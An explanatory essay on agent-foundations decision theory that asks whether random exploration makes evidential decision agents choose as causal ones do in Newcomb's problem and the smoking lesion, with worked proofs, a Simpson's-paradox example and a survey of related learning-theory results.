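# Whether exploration makes evidential decision agents behave like causal decision agents

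## Evidential choice, causal choice and exploration

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) are rival accounts of rational choice under uncertainty. Under both, an agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the action's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The theories differ in which probabilities they use. An evidential agent uses the probabilities it would hold on learning that it had taken the action. A causal agent uses the probabilities that would result from setting the action from outside and leaving everything the action does not cause unchanged.

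Evidential and causal decision theory agree on most decisions. For example, studying raises a student's chance of passing, so learning that she had studied would also make her more confident of passing. The two theories differ when an action is evidence of something it does not cause.

A learning program often starts without any probabilities. It tries its options, sometimes at random, and records the reward from each. Some researchers in agent foundations, the theoretical study of how idealised agents reason and choose, have argued that these random trials make an evidential agent choose as a causal agent would.

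### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case on which the theories disagree, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. Its wording varies across the literature (*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, 2026). Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give a version with the usual sums. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and a closed box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the closed box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor, whose past predictions were right 99% of the time, has already forecast the choice. She put the million in the closed box if she expected the agent to one-box, and otherwise left it empty. She has now gone, and the agent knows all of this.

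| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let dollars stand for utility, and read the 99% as holding for one-boxers and two-boxers alike. EDT scores an action *a* by its conditional expectation, written E[U | a]. With *s* running over the possible states of the world (here, closed box full or closed box empty), the definition is

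E[U | a] = sum over s of P(s | a) × U(a, s),

where P(s | a) is the probability of the state given that the agent took the action. For the two options this comes to

E[U | one box] = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

E[U | both boxes] = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

So the evidential agent takes one box. It would do the same with a much less accurate predictor, because one-boxing has the higher conditional expectation whenever the predictor is right with probability above 0.5005. That threshold depends on how the two prizes compare. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) puts $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the closed one, which raises the threshold to 0.55.

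CDT scores an action by its causal expectation, written E[U | do(a)], the average utility that would follow from imposing the action. Nothing the agent does now can alter the contents of the closed box, so the probability of each state stays the same whichever action is under consideration:

E[U | do(a)] = sum over s of P(s) × U(a, s).

Let *q* be the agent's probability that the closed box is full. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000 × *q*, and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × *q* + $1,000, so two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more whatever the value of *q*. Decision theorists say that two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing, because it pays more whether the box is full or empty.

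An agent that is certain it will two-box therefore puts the chance of a full box at 1%. Its causal expectation for two-boxing is $11,000, the same as the conditional expectation above. The two calculations differ only on one-boxing, the option it will not take. Its causal expectation for one-boxing is $10,000, because the box would still have had a 1% chance of being full. Its evidential expectation is $990,000, because the box is nearly always full for agents that one-box.

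Philosophers have disagreed for more than fifty years about which figure should guide the choice, and the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lays out the main considerations on each side. Suppose that a friend of the agent can see into the closed box and will signal which choice would leave the agent richer. She will signal "both" whether the box is full or empty. The agent can work out this advice without seeing the signal, and it seems perverse to act against advice that one knows a fully informed friend would give. The argument for one-boxing is that people who one-box nearly always leave with a million, while people who two-box nearly always leave with a thousand. Defenders of two-boxing answer that business-class passengers are also richer than economy passengers, yet nobody gets rich by buying the more expensive ticket. On their view, the one-boxers had better options and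 did not choose the best of them.

### The common cause

A prediction made yesterday cannot be an effect of an action taken today, so if the two match 99% of the time, they must have a common cause. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) represents this with a causal graph, a diagram in which every arrow runs from a cause to something it directly affects. The graph for Newcomb's problem has four points: the agent's predisposition to one-box or two-box, the prediction, the action and the payoff. One arrow runs from the predisposition to the action, and another runs from it to the prediction, because the predictor studied what sort of agent she was dealing with. Arrows also run from the prediction and the action to the payoff, but no arrow joins the prediction and the action. For a computer program, the predisposition is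 the decision procedure written into its code, which a predictor might read or run in advance.

An evidential agent reasons along every connection in this graph, including backwards along an arrow. Suppose it begins undecided, with an even chance of either choice, so that the closed box has a 50% chance of being full. When it supposes that it takes one box, it infers that its decision procedure is probably the one-boxing sort, that the predictor probably detected this, and that the box is probably full. This raises the probability that the box is full from 50% to 99%. The same reasoning lowers it to 1% when the agent supposes that it takes both boxes.

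A causal agent evaluates each action as do(a). This notation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal models, stands for an outside intervention that sets the action directly, which removes the arrow from the decision procedure to the action. The action then provides no evidence about the prediction, so the chance of a full box stays at 50% for both options. The expected payoff is $500,000 for taking one box and $501,000 for taking both.

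Evidential and causal decision theory can score an action differently only when the action is evidence about its own causes. *Mixed Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, concludes from this that an agent that can already observe every direct cause of its action gets the same score from both theories. They differ in Newcomb's problem only because the agent cannot observe what its decision procedure will output until it has decided.

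The same graph can make EDT look bad. Suppose, as tobacco companies once suggested, that smoking does not cause cancer, and that a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a toy example in which smoking is worth 1 unit of utility and cancer is worth −10. Someone is 80% sure she has cancer supposing she smokes, and 20% sure supposing she does not. Her conditional expectation is −7 for smoking and −2 for abstaining, so as an evidential agent she abstains. But she believes that abstaining does nothing to protect her. She either has the gene or lacks it, and in both cases she is 1 unit better off smoking, so as a causal agent she smokes. Many people who are drawn to one-boxing find abstaining absurd, although a hidden common cause links the act to the outcome in both problems.

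### Policies, actions and exploration

Both calculations above used numbers the agent already had, such as the 99%. An agent without such numbers needs some way to learn how much reward each option gives.

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, agents learn from the rewards their actions bring. The simplest setting is the bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses from the same set of actions, receives a payoff each time and tries to maximize its total payoff. Newcomb's problem takes this form if the agent plays it many times, with a new prediction and newly filled boxes in each round. The agent need not know the predictor's accuracy, or even that there is a predictor.

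A standard learner keeps a running average of each action's payoffs. When it takes an action for the *n*th time, it moves that action's average towards the new payoff by one *n*th of the difference. If one-boxing has averaged $750,000 over four rounds and pays nothing on the fifth, the new average is $750,000 − $750,000/5 = $600,000. The learner needs no causal graph or theory of the predictor to do this.

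If the agent always took the action with the highest average so far, it could get stuck. Suppose it one-boxes in the first round, the predictor makes one of her rare mistakes, and the agent gets nothing. It then two-boxes and gets $1,000. From then on two-boxing has the better record, so the agent never finds out what one-boxing usually pays. *Exploration* guards against this. In the most common scheme, called epsilon-greedy, the agent usually takes the action it rates best, but with some small probability ε it lets a random device pick among all the actions. With two actions and ε set at 0.1, it takes its favourite 95% of the time and the other action 5% of the time, since half of the random picks land on the favourite. The rounds in which the random device picks are *exploration rounds*, and the others are *deliberate rounds*.

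Exploration requires us to distinguish an agent's *policy*, the probabilities with which it takes each action, from the action it actually takes. An agent that tosses a fair coin and one-boxes on heads has a policy of one-boxing half the time, even when the coin lands tails and it takes both boxes. The distinction matters because other parties may respond to the policy. Textbook reinforcement learning assumes that payoffs depend only on the situation and the action taken, but Aryal and colleagues point out that human drivers adjust to the driving style they expect from an autonomous car, and that users adapt to the known habits of a recommendation system. Newcomb's predictor is an extreme case. In Aryal and colleagues' version, the predictor bases her forecast on the agent's probability of one-boxing, though other predictors might foresee the action that the random device will pick.

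Besides gathering data, exploration keeps E[U | a] defined for every action available to an evidential agent. Probability theory defines P(s | a) as P(s and a) divided by P(a), so E[U | a] is undefined for an action that the agent is certain not to take, and exploration keeps every action's probability above zero. Yudkowsky and Soares don't have such a guarantee, so they have to exclude an agent already certain that it will two-box from their claim that an evidential agent one-boxes.

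MacDermott and colleagues also describe how to estimate the expectations that each theory uses. One can estimate conditional expectations by watching similar agents face the problem and recording their choices and payoffs. Causal expectations require an experiment in which an outsider assigns actions to agents at random, as a medical trial assigns patients to a drug or a placebo, in a way that the predictor could not have foreseen. An exploring agent seems to observe and experiment at once. Its running average for one-boxing is its average payoff *given* that it one-boxed, which is the quantity an evidential agent uses. But if the average comes from rounds in which a random device made the choice, it resembles the result of a trial. An evidential agent that knows the predictor's accuracy takes one box and expects $990,000. It is much less clear whether an evidential agent that has to learn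 the value of each action by exploring will end up following the evidential rule or the causal one.

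## The argument that random choice removes the difference

The case for the causal rule starts from the random device. If the device makes the agent take one box, and the predictor could not have foreseen this, the choice is no evidence about what she predicted. The correlation that led an evidential agent to one-box is gone, and only the effects of the action are left to learn. The argument needs five premises:

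- P1. Every action sometimes comes up in an exploration round, whatever the agent has observed beforehand.
- P2. The agent estimates an action's value from those exploration rounds alone.
- P3. The random bits are independent of everything the action does not cause, including the prediction.
- P4. The random bits played no part in selecting what the agent observed before acting.
- P5. An action has the same effect whether the random device or the agent's deliberation produced it.

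P1 guarantees that the agent has data on every action. Under P2 the agent ignores what it earned in deliberate rounds, whereas the running average described earlier includes those earnings. P3 covers the bit that decides whether to explore as well as the bits that pick the action. So the closed box is full just as often in exploration rounds as in deliberate ones, and what the agent learns in one kind of round applies to the other.

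P3 can hold without P4. Suppose you and a friend each toss a coin, and a third person rings a bell if the coins match. The coins are independent, but the bell depends on both, so once you hear it, you can infer from your coin how hers landed. Similarly, an agent can infer facts about the world from its own random bits if, before acting, it observes something that depends on both.

P5 resembles the standard principle in causal inference that forcing someone to do what she would have done anyway changes nothing else. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* calls this principle "consistency". P5 is stronger, since it also requires that the rest of the world not be affected by how the agent arrived at its action.

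### The proof

Let *z* be a full description of whatever affects the payoff and is not an effect of the action. In Newcomb's problem, *z* is just whether the closed box is full. Let *o* be what the agent has observed before acting, and let U(a, z) be the average payoff of action *a* in state *z*. The causal expectation defined earlier, for an agent that has observed *o*, is then

E[U | do(a), o] = sum over z of P(z | o) × U(a, z).

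The agent's data are its average payoffs in exploration rounds. For action *a* and observation *o*, the long-run average is E[U | a, explore, o]. The claim is that this average equals the causal expected utility of *a* given *o*.

1. By P1, exploration rounds with this action and this observation do occur, so the average exists. Splitting it by state gives

   E[U | a, explore, o] = sum over z of P(z | a, explore, o) × E[U | a, z, explore, o].

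2. Let *b* be any particular output of the random device. Bayes' rule gives

   P(z | b, o) = P(o | z, b) × P(z | b) / P(o | b).

P(z | b) equals P(z) by P3, and P(o | z, b) equals P(o | z) by P4. The denominator is the sum of the numerator over all states, so it equals P(o). The right-hand side is now P(o | z) × P(z) / P(o), which is P(z | o).

3. "The agent explored and the device picked *a*" is true for some outputs *b* and false for the rest. Step 2 gives the same answer for every output, so P(z | a, explore, o) = P(z | o).

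4. By P5, E[U | a, z, explore, o] = U(a, z).

5. Putting steps 3 and 4 into step 1,

   E[U | a, explore, o] = sum over z of P(z | o) × U(a, z) = E[U | do(a), o].

In Newcomb's problem the agent observes nothing relevant before it acts, so *o* drops out, leaving E[U | a, explore] = E[U | do(a)]. By P2, the agent acts on the left-hand side once it has explored often enough for its averages to settle.

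The argument depends mostly on step 3. In a 1981 passage quoted in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026), the philosopher David Lewis held that a causal decision theorist must weight the states by probabilities that are not conditional on the act. The exploring agent does condition on the act, but in exploration rounds conditioning doesn't change the weights.

### Trials and interventions

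Randomised medical trials rely on the same reasoning. People who choose to take a medicine may care more about their health than people who don't, and may do better for that reason. In a trial, participants take it because the experimenters assigned them to the treatment group, so, as *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions* points out, taking it is no evidence of being health-conscious.

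Each premise has a counterpart in the trial. Some patients must land in each group (P1), and the analysts must leave out people who picked their own treatment (P2). The assignment must have nothing to do with the patients' health (P3). If a doctor can see the next assignment before she enrols a patient, she might admit only healthy patients when the next assignment is to a harsh drug. The groups then differ in health even though the coin was fair, so P4 fails. The drug must also work equally well for patients who later choose it for themselves (P5).

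The proof also shows that the exploring agent still picks the action with the highest conditional expectation, but it conditions on "the device picked *a*", where the evidential agent of the previous section conditioned on "I took *a*". Glymour and Meek (1994) argued in *Conditioning and Intervening* that much of the quarrel between evidential and causal decision theorists comes from confusing two such events, something happening and someone acting from outside to make it happen. As Stern (2019) summarises their account in *Decision and Intervention*, an agent that maximises conditional expected utility will follow causal advice if it sees itself as intervening, and evidential advice if it does not. Glymour and Meek do not say how the agent should see itself.

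In an exploration round, the agent's choice is clearly an intervention, because the random device acts on it from outside. Deliberate rounds are harder to classify, because the agent's own decision procedure produces the action and the predictor may have studied that procedure. P2 requires an agent to value its deliberate choices as if they were interventions, so it stipulates an answer to a question that Glymour and Meek left open. Someone who thinks that evidential agents should one-box has good reason to reject P2.

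### Smoking and the gene

The smoking case from the previous section, in which smoking is worth 1 unit of utility and cancer −10, shows how random choice affects the numbers. The gene produces a correlation between smoking and cancer although neither causes the other, which statisticians call *confounding*.

Suppose half of a population of 1,600 people carry the gene and, for simplicity, that all the carriers get cancer and nobody else does. When people choose for themselves, 640 of the 800 carriers smoke, and so do 160 of the 800 non-carriers. So 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers get cancer, which are the chances used earlier. Now suppose that a fair coin decides whether each person smokes, and that exactly half of each group ends up smoking.

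| | Smokers with the gene | Abstainers with the gene | Average utility of smokers | Average utility of abstainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People choose for themselves | 640 of 800 | 160 of 800 | −7 | −2 |
| A coin chooses | 400 of 800 | 400 of 800 | −4 | −5 |

The first row gives the conditional expectations calculated earlier. When the coin determines who smokes, both groups have a 50% rate of cancer, so the expected value of smoking is 1 − 5 = −4 and that of abstaining is −5. These are the causal expectations, because the average would be −4 if everyone smoked and −5 if nobody did. The same 800 people get cancer in every case. Smoking goes from 5 units worse than abstaining to 1 unit better only because smokers no longer carry the gene more often than abstainers do.

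If the coin decided for only 160 people picked at random and the rest chose for themselves, the averages within the 160 would be the same as if it had decided for everyone, apart from chance variation. Likewise, an exploring agent learns the causal values from the small share of rounds in which the device chose.

### Agreement without a trial

Some defenders of EDT think that an evidential agent can reach the causal answer here without any trial, because the gene must influence the choice somehow and the agent may be able to observe how. Suppose the gene works entirely through a craving that people can feel. Of the 800 carriers, 700 have the craving, and of the 800 non-carriers, 100 do. In both groups, 90% of those with the craving smoke and 10% of those without it do. This gives 640 smokers among the carriers and 160 among the non-carriers, as before.

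Now consider someone who feels the craving. Of the 800 people like her, 720 smoke and 80 abstain. Among them, 630 smokers and 70 abstainers carry the gene, which is 87.5% of each group. So once she has taken her craving into account, her decision is no further evidence about her genes. Her conditional expectation is −7.75 for smoking and −8.75 for abstaining, so she smokes. For someone without the craving, the values are −0.25 and −1.25, so she also smokes if she cares only about these payoffs. Philosophers call this argument the *tickle defence*, after the urge, or "tickle", that the agent notices in herself.

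According to the Alignment Forum essay mentioned earlier, the two theories agree in the same way whenever an agent already knows everything that directly influences its action. Those influences screen off any common cause, so the action adds no further information about it and E[U | a, o] = E[U | do(a), o].

Observing the hidden state also removes the difference. In a variant called Transparent Newcomb, both boxes are see-through. MacDermott and colleagues note that the choice then gives no information about the contents, because the agent already knows them. According to Neal, supporters of both theories widely agree that taking both boxes is rational in this case.

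The same reasoning suggests that the agent should be careful about whose records it uses. The smokers in the 80% figure are mostly people who gave in to a craving, and an agent that acts on calculated expected utilities is not a random draw from that group. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* makes a related point about its own model of the problem, in which the gene affects neither people's decision theories nor their beliefs. If everyone in that model followed EDT or CDT, the gene could not influence who smokes, so the correlation exists only because some people choose in other ways.

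This approach has two weaknesses. First, the agent has to know what influences its choice, and much of that may be hidden from it, as the output of its decision procedure is in Newcomb's problem. Second, if the known influences completely determine the choice, the conditional expectation for the other action is undefined. Exploration solves this second problem.

Critics add that EDT, as textbooks define it, gives no way to decide which facts to condition on. Suppose a doctor has records of HIV patients, and earlier doctors gave a drug mostly to the sickest. Treated patients died more often, so a naive reader of the records would conclude that the drug kills. Comparing patients with the same chart removes this distortion if the earlier doctors relied only on the charts, but not if they also relied on how ill a patient looked and never wrote that down. The doctor therefore needs to know how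 the earlier doctors chose treatments to tell which comparison is fair. Critics say that this is causal knowledge, so anyone who uses it has already left EDT. Defenders reply that an evidential agent may use any information that bears on the outcome, including information about where its data came from.

Randomising avoids much of this dispute. In an exploration round, the random bits are the only direct cause of the action, and by P3 they have no connection to the patient's health, the gene or the prediction. No common cause remains, so the agent can get the causal values without knowing about its cravings or drawing a causal graph.

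### What exploration leaves fixed

The proof holds the agent's current policy fixed. P(z) is the probability of state z under that policy, and E[U | do(a)] is the value of taking *a* once without changing the policy.

Neal illustrates this with an example in which everyone who faces Newcomb's problem chooses at random. Half of them take one box with probability 0.8, and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell which group a person is in but cannot foresee the outcome of anyone's random choice. She fills the opaque box for everyone in the 0.8 group and leaves it empty for everyone in the 0.2 group, so she is right 80% of the time.

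With the usual payoffs, someone in the 0.8 group gets $1,000,000 when her draw selects one box and $1,001,000 when it selects both. In the 0.2 group the figures are $0 and $1,000. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more in each group, and anyone in either group could learn this by exploring. But the average payoff is $1,000,200 in the 0.8 group and $800 in the 0.2 group, and nobody could discover that difference by comparing random draws within her own group.

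The same thing happens to an exploring agent whose predictor reads its policy with 99% accuracy. While the agent mostly one-boxes, its exploration rounds average $990,000 for one box and $991,000 for both, so it switches to taking both. The predictor then usually predicts two-boxing, and the averages fall to $10,000 and $11,000. Two-boxing still averages $1,000 more, so the agent never switches back.

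*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* measures what exploration misses, which is how much people would earn on average if someone could set their decision theory, for instance through education. The predictor might detect the change through eye movements, body language or brain activity. Assuming that agents have accurate beliefs and that the predictor is good enough for evidential agents to one-box, causal decision theory earns more only if adopting it raises the chance of a two-box prediction by less than the ratio of the small prize to the large one. With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, that is a tenth of a percentage point. A predictor with almost any ability to detect the agent's decision theory would therefore make the evidential theory more profitable, even though two-boxing pays $1,000 more in every exploration round.

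Parties other than Newcomb's predictor might also respond to a policy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an exploring agent that applies for a job as a security guard in a world where everyone else explores too. A random theft might gain the agent a lot, because the interviewer may be unable to predict it or may not think a single theft worth punishing. But if the agent stole habitually, it would look untrustworthy and lose the job. Its exploration rounds would record the gain from each theft but not the damage that a policy of stealing would do to its reputation.

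## Estimates from random rounds and estimates from all rounds

Ordinary learners do not satisfy P2, because their running averages include deliberate rounds as well as exploration rounds. Exploration alone does not make these pooled estimates causal.

### Two thousand rounds

In this hypothetical example, whose numbers don't come from a published study, an agent plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly with the usual prizes. It explores in 10% of rounds, choosing each option with equal probability. The predictor knows the agent's current policy but can't predict individual choices, and she fills the closed box with probability equal to the agent's current chance of one-boxing. The agent rates one-boxing best for the first 1,000 rounds and two-boxing best for the next 1,000.

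In the first phase, the agent one-boxes in all 900 deliberate rounds and in 50 of the 100 exploration rounds. Its chance of one-boxing is therefore 95%, and the box is full 95% of the time whichever action it takes. In the second phase, the chances of one-boxing and of a full box are both 5%.

| | Rounds with one box | Average payoff | Rounds with both boxes | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
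| Agent favours one box | 950 | $950,000 | 50 | $951,000 |
| Agent favours both boxes | 50 | $50,000 | 950 | $51,000 |

The pooled estimates use every round:

One box: (950 × $950,000 + 50 × $50,000) / 1,000 = $905,000

Both boxes: (50 × $951,000 + 950 × $51,000) / 1,000 = $96,000.

The exploration-only estimates use 50 rounds of each action from each phase:

One box: (50 × $950,000 + 50 × $50,000) / 100 = $500,000

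Both boxes: (50 × $951,000 + 50 × $51,000) / 100 = $501,000.

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each phase, yet it looks $809,000 worse when the phases are pooled. This reversal is an example of *Simpson's paradox*. It happens because 95% of the one-boxing rounds come from the phase in which the box was usually full, and 95% of the two-boxing rounds come from the phase in which it was usually empty. The agent's action is therefore evidence about the box in the pooled record, because it indicates which phase the round came from, but it is not evidence about the box within a phase. The agent's changing policy plays the same role as the gene in the smoking case.

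Suppose the chance of one-boxing has mean *m* and variance *v* across rounds. A round in which the chance is *q* contributes to the one-boxing record in proportion to *q*, and its box is full with probability *q*, so the box is full in a fraction *m* + *v*/*m* of one-boxing rounds. The same reasoning gives *m* − *v*/(1 − *m*) for two-boxing rounds. The gap between these fractions is *v*/(*m*(1 − *m*)). Pooled estimates favour one-boxing when the policy varies enough for this gap to exceed 0.001, the ratio of the small prize to the large one. In the example, *m* is 0.5 and *v* is 0.2025, so the gap is 0.81.

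If the policy never changes, *v* is zero and the pooled estimate for two-boxing is $1,000 higher than the one for one-boxing, as it is when only exploration rounds are used. But for an agent whose chance of one-boxing averages 50%, a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points in that chance is enough to make the pooled estimate for one-boxing higher.

The effect of one change of policy fades if the policy then stays the same, but this can take a very long time. Suppose that after the 2,000 rounds the agent acts on its pooled estimates and returns to one-boxing, still exploring 10% of the time. Its occasional two-boxing rounds average $951,000 and slowly raise its pooled estimate for two-boxing from $96,000. On average, it would take about 17 million more rounds for that estimate to overtake the one for one-boxing.

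### Which rounds should count

The exploration-only estimates avoid the paradox because the device picks each action equally often in both phases. They would fail if the device picked the agent's current favourite more often. For example, suppose it picked the favourite in 80 of every 100 exploration rounds. With a 98% chance of a full box in the first phase and a 2% chance in the second, the exploration-only estimates would be $788,000 for one box and $213,000 for both. P3 therefore has to hold across the whole record, so that the device's output is independent of the policy the agent was following. Some common learners have no such device. Under the *softmax* rule, every choice is random and the probability of an action rises with its estimated value, so there is no separate set of exploration rounds to average over.

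A defender of one-boxing can object that P2 discards the rounds that matter most. A deliberating agent knows that the random device is not choosing for it. In the example's 1,800 deliberate rounds, one-boxing averaged $950,000 and two-boxing $51,000. But an agent that had always favoured one action would have no deliberate rounds in which it took the other.

The case for P2 is that pooled records can mislead about ordinary facts. Suppose the closed box was full 95% of the time in the first 1,000 rounds and 5% of the time in the next 1,000 for reasons unrelated to the agent, and the agent's favourite option happened to change at the same time. The record would look the same, and the pooled estimates would still put one-boxing $809,000 ahead, although a habit of one-boxing earns nothing extra in this world. An evidential agent would want to condition on the date, or on whatever made the box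 full, but it can do so only if it knows that these matter. The exploration-only estimates favour two-boxing by $1,000 in both worlds, which is the right figure for a single choice in each.

### Doing what has worked

In *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, Oesterheld (2018) reaches the opposite result from the argument for causal behaviour. The agent in the note faces a series of Newcomb-like problems and learns by the *law of effect*, a principle from psychology, repeating whatever high rewards have followed in similar situations. According to Oesterheld, this agent ends up following EDT. It learns only from the payoffs it received. A decision theory that relies on what untaken actions would have paid may seem untestable, because nobody can observe those payoffs.

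He calls the result trivial to prove. Suppose the agent takes each action many times, and the payoffs following action *a* behave like independent draws from the distribution of payoffs given *a*. By the law of large numbers, their average approaches E[U | a]. An agent that chooses the action with the highest average payoff so far therefore chooses the one with the highest conditional expectation, as the evidential rule prescribes.

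This reasoning requires the predictor's accuracy to be stable for each action. If she is right 99% of the time when the agent one-boxes and 99% of the time when it two-boxes, however it came to choose, the averages approach $990,000 and $11,000. In the 2,000-round example, the contents of the box change with the policy, so E[U | a] has no fixed value for the averages to approach, and the pooled figures depend on how long the agent favoured each action.

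Oesterheld's point about untestable counterfactuals is not an objection to the exploration-only estimate either, because that estimate also uses only payoffs the agent received. It takes them from the rounds in which the agent chose at random, which makes the comparison between actions fair.

### Selection among types

Learning can also act on more than a single choice. *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem* (Albert and Heiner, 2001) models a population of people whose choices are predicted and a population of predictors, matched at random. Each predictor can observe the type of the person she faces. People of one type, called *backtrackers*, reason from their choice back to the prediction when they calculate expected utilities, so they one-box. People of the other type treat the prediction as disconnected from their choice, so they two-box.

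With the usual prizes and predictors who always identify people's types correctly, backtrackers would get $1,000,000 and the others $1,000. If the more successful type spreads, the population comes to consist of one-boxers. Albert and Heiner conclude that evolution favours backtracking whenever people are predictable, and they use an explicit causal analysis to show that this does not depend on unusual assumptions about causation.

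A person's type is the predisposition in the causal graph described earlier, so changing it causes a different prediction. Even a causal decision theorist could therefore recommend becoming a backtracker if she were able to choose her type before the predictor looked.

### Why the results are compatible

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), attribute the difference to what the learner assigns values to. In the work of Albert and Heiner and in Oesterheld's note, the learner assigns values to policies, or more generally to whatever the agent chooses, and it converges to the option with the highest evidential expected utility. Bell and colleagues' learners also choose among policies, but they assign values to single actions.

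The 2,000 rounds can be scored either way. The agent averaged $950,050 over the 1,000 rounds in which it favoured one box, including the 50 in which it explored two-boxing, and $50,950 over the 1,000 rounds in which it favoured both boxes.

| What the agent values | Rounds it averages over | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single actions | Exploration rounds only | $500,000 | $501,000 |
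| Single actions | All rounds | $905,000 | $96,000 |
| Whole policies | All rounds | $950,050 | $50,950 |

All three rows are correct summaries of the same record. The argument for causal behaviour uses the top row, and its proof does not cover the other two. Oesterheld's result is about the kind of average in the middle row, when the predictor's accuracy is stable, and Albert and Heiner's is about the kind in the bottom row. Anyone who says that exploration turns EDT into CDT therefore has to explain why an evidential agent should use the top row.

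The table assumes that the agent sees its winnings. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) considers an agent that maximises a score from an overseer. An overseer who sees only the agent's action may set the score to the winnings she expects given that action. Against a predictor who is right 90% of the time, that is $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. Oesterheld does not analyse learning, but an agent that explored under this overseer would get the same scores in exploration rounds. It would learn to one-box even if it obeyed P2, because its action causes the score.

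### Testing hypotheses that promise payoffs

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a standard for learning agents that, unlike the approaches discussed so far, doesn't compare averages. The theory is meant for agents that cannot work out every logical consequence of what they know, and whose environment may contain a description of them.

One of their examples shows why such environments cause trouble. An agent can take a sure payoff of 1/2, or an option that pays 1 if the agent's program picks the sure payoff on this problem and 0 otherwise. No agent can know the value of both options and always take the better one, because each choice makes the other option better. No agent ever receives the payoff of 1 either, because anyone who takes the second option gets 0. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore define payoffs only for the actions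 an agent actually takes.

In their theory a *hypothesis* is a rule that, in each round, recommends an action and states the payoff it will bring, which they call a *promise*. The agent also states an estimate of its own payoff in each round. It has to meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its payoffs on average.
- If a hypothesis's promises exceed the agent's estimates infinitely often, the agent must have tested the hypothesis by taking the actions it recommends, and the running total of payoffs minus promises on those tests must fall without limit.

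So an agent may keep ignoring a hypothesis's attractive promise only if it has tested the promise and found it false. This requirement covers only hypotheses in a chosen set, such as those that a computer can evaluate within some time limit.

Promises address the problem of biased tests. Suppose the agent is offered a few numbers in each round and receives the one it picks. The best rule is to always pick the largest. But if the agent tests that rule only in rounds where every number is small, and tests a worse rule when the numbers are large, the worse rule will have the better average. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that testing at random would fix this, as it does in a medical trial, provided that the random device is independent of the problems. Their own solution does not need a random device. The best rule's promise can be small in poor rounds and large in good ones, so its rewards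 match its promises whichever rounds the agent uses as tests.

They also show how to build such an agent by running an auction among the hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis has a wealth, and its bid is its promise or its wealth, whichever is lower. The agent takes the action recommended by the highest bidder and uses the bid as its estimate. The winner's wealth then falls by the bid and rises by the payoff. All hypotheses also receive small allowances, which add up to infinity for each one over time, so the agent retests even hypotheses with poor records. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, which keeps the agent from overestimating in the long run.

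### What the theory implies about predictors

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if some option yields a reward of at least a certain amount whenever the agent takes it, and the agent can efficiently identify the option and the amount, then the agent's long-run average reward is at least that amount. They conclude that the agent learns to one-box in Newcomb's problem.

To see why, suppose the predictor is perfect and divide all payoffs by $1,001,000, so that they lie between 0 and 1. One-boxing then pays about 0.999 and two-boxing about 0.001. A hypothesis that recommends one box and promises 0.999 gets exactly what it promised in every test, so its record never falls and the agent can't keep rejecting it. From some round on, the agent's own estimate must therefore be at least 0.999. Since its estimates do not exceed its payoffs on average, it must earn 0.999 in the long run, which requires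 its share of two-boxing rounds to shrink to zero. A hypothesis that recommends both boxes and promises the full $1,001,000 falls short by nearly that whole amount in each test.

A companion result for random payoffs extends this to imperfect predictors. If the predictor is right 99% of the time and her mistakes are independent from round to round, the agent's average must reach at least 0.989, the value of always one-boxing.

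The usual standard in the theory of bandit problems points the other way. It asks the agent to keep its *regret* low, meaning the difference between what it earned and what the best option would have earned with the environment's response held fixed. That last clause makes it a causal standard. Oesterheld and colleagues test it on a version of Newcomb's problem in which payoffs depend on *p*, the agent's chance of one-boxing. One-boxing pays 1/4 + *p*/2, and two-boxing pays *p*/4 more. The expected payoff is

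1/4 + *p*/2 + (1 − *p*) × *p*/4,

which rises from 1/4 for an agent that never one-boxes to 3/4 for one that always does. The regret is *p*²/4, which is zero for the agent that never one-boxes. Minimising regret here means earning as little as possible. An agent with an independent random device can drive its average regret to zero in problems like this, but Oesterheld and colleagues see no reason to require that of a rational agent.

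Their own theory does not settle this case for every agent, though. The auction uses no random device, so a predictor who knows the program can foresee each choice, and *p* is always 0 or 1. One-boxing then pays 3/4 every time, and the agent learns to one-box. But suppose an agent meeting the same two conditions normally two-boxes and tests one-boxing only in rare random rounds. Because *p* stays small, each test pays barely more than 1/4, and a hypothesis that promises 3/4 for one-boxing repeatedly falls far short. The guarantee does not help, because it covers only a payoff that the agent gets whenever it takes the action, which here is little more than 1/4. Random testing can thus lead to the causal answer even in a theory that its creators describe as generally agreeing with EDT.

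Random tests can also have the opposite effect when the environment contains another learner. Oesterheld and colleagues consider two of their agents playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each agent cares only about its payoff in the current round. Learners that minimise regret end up defecting, but the agents in this theory can settle on cooperating nearly all the time, although the theory doesn't guarantee that they will.

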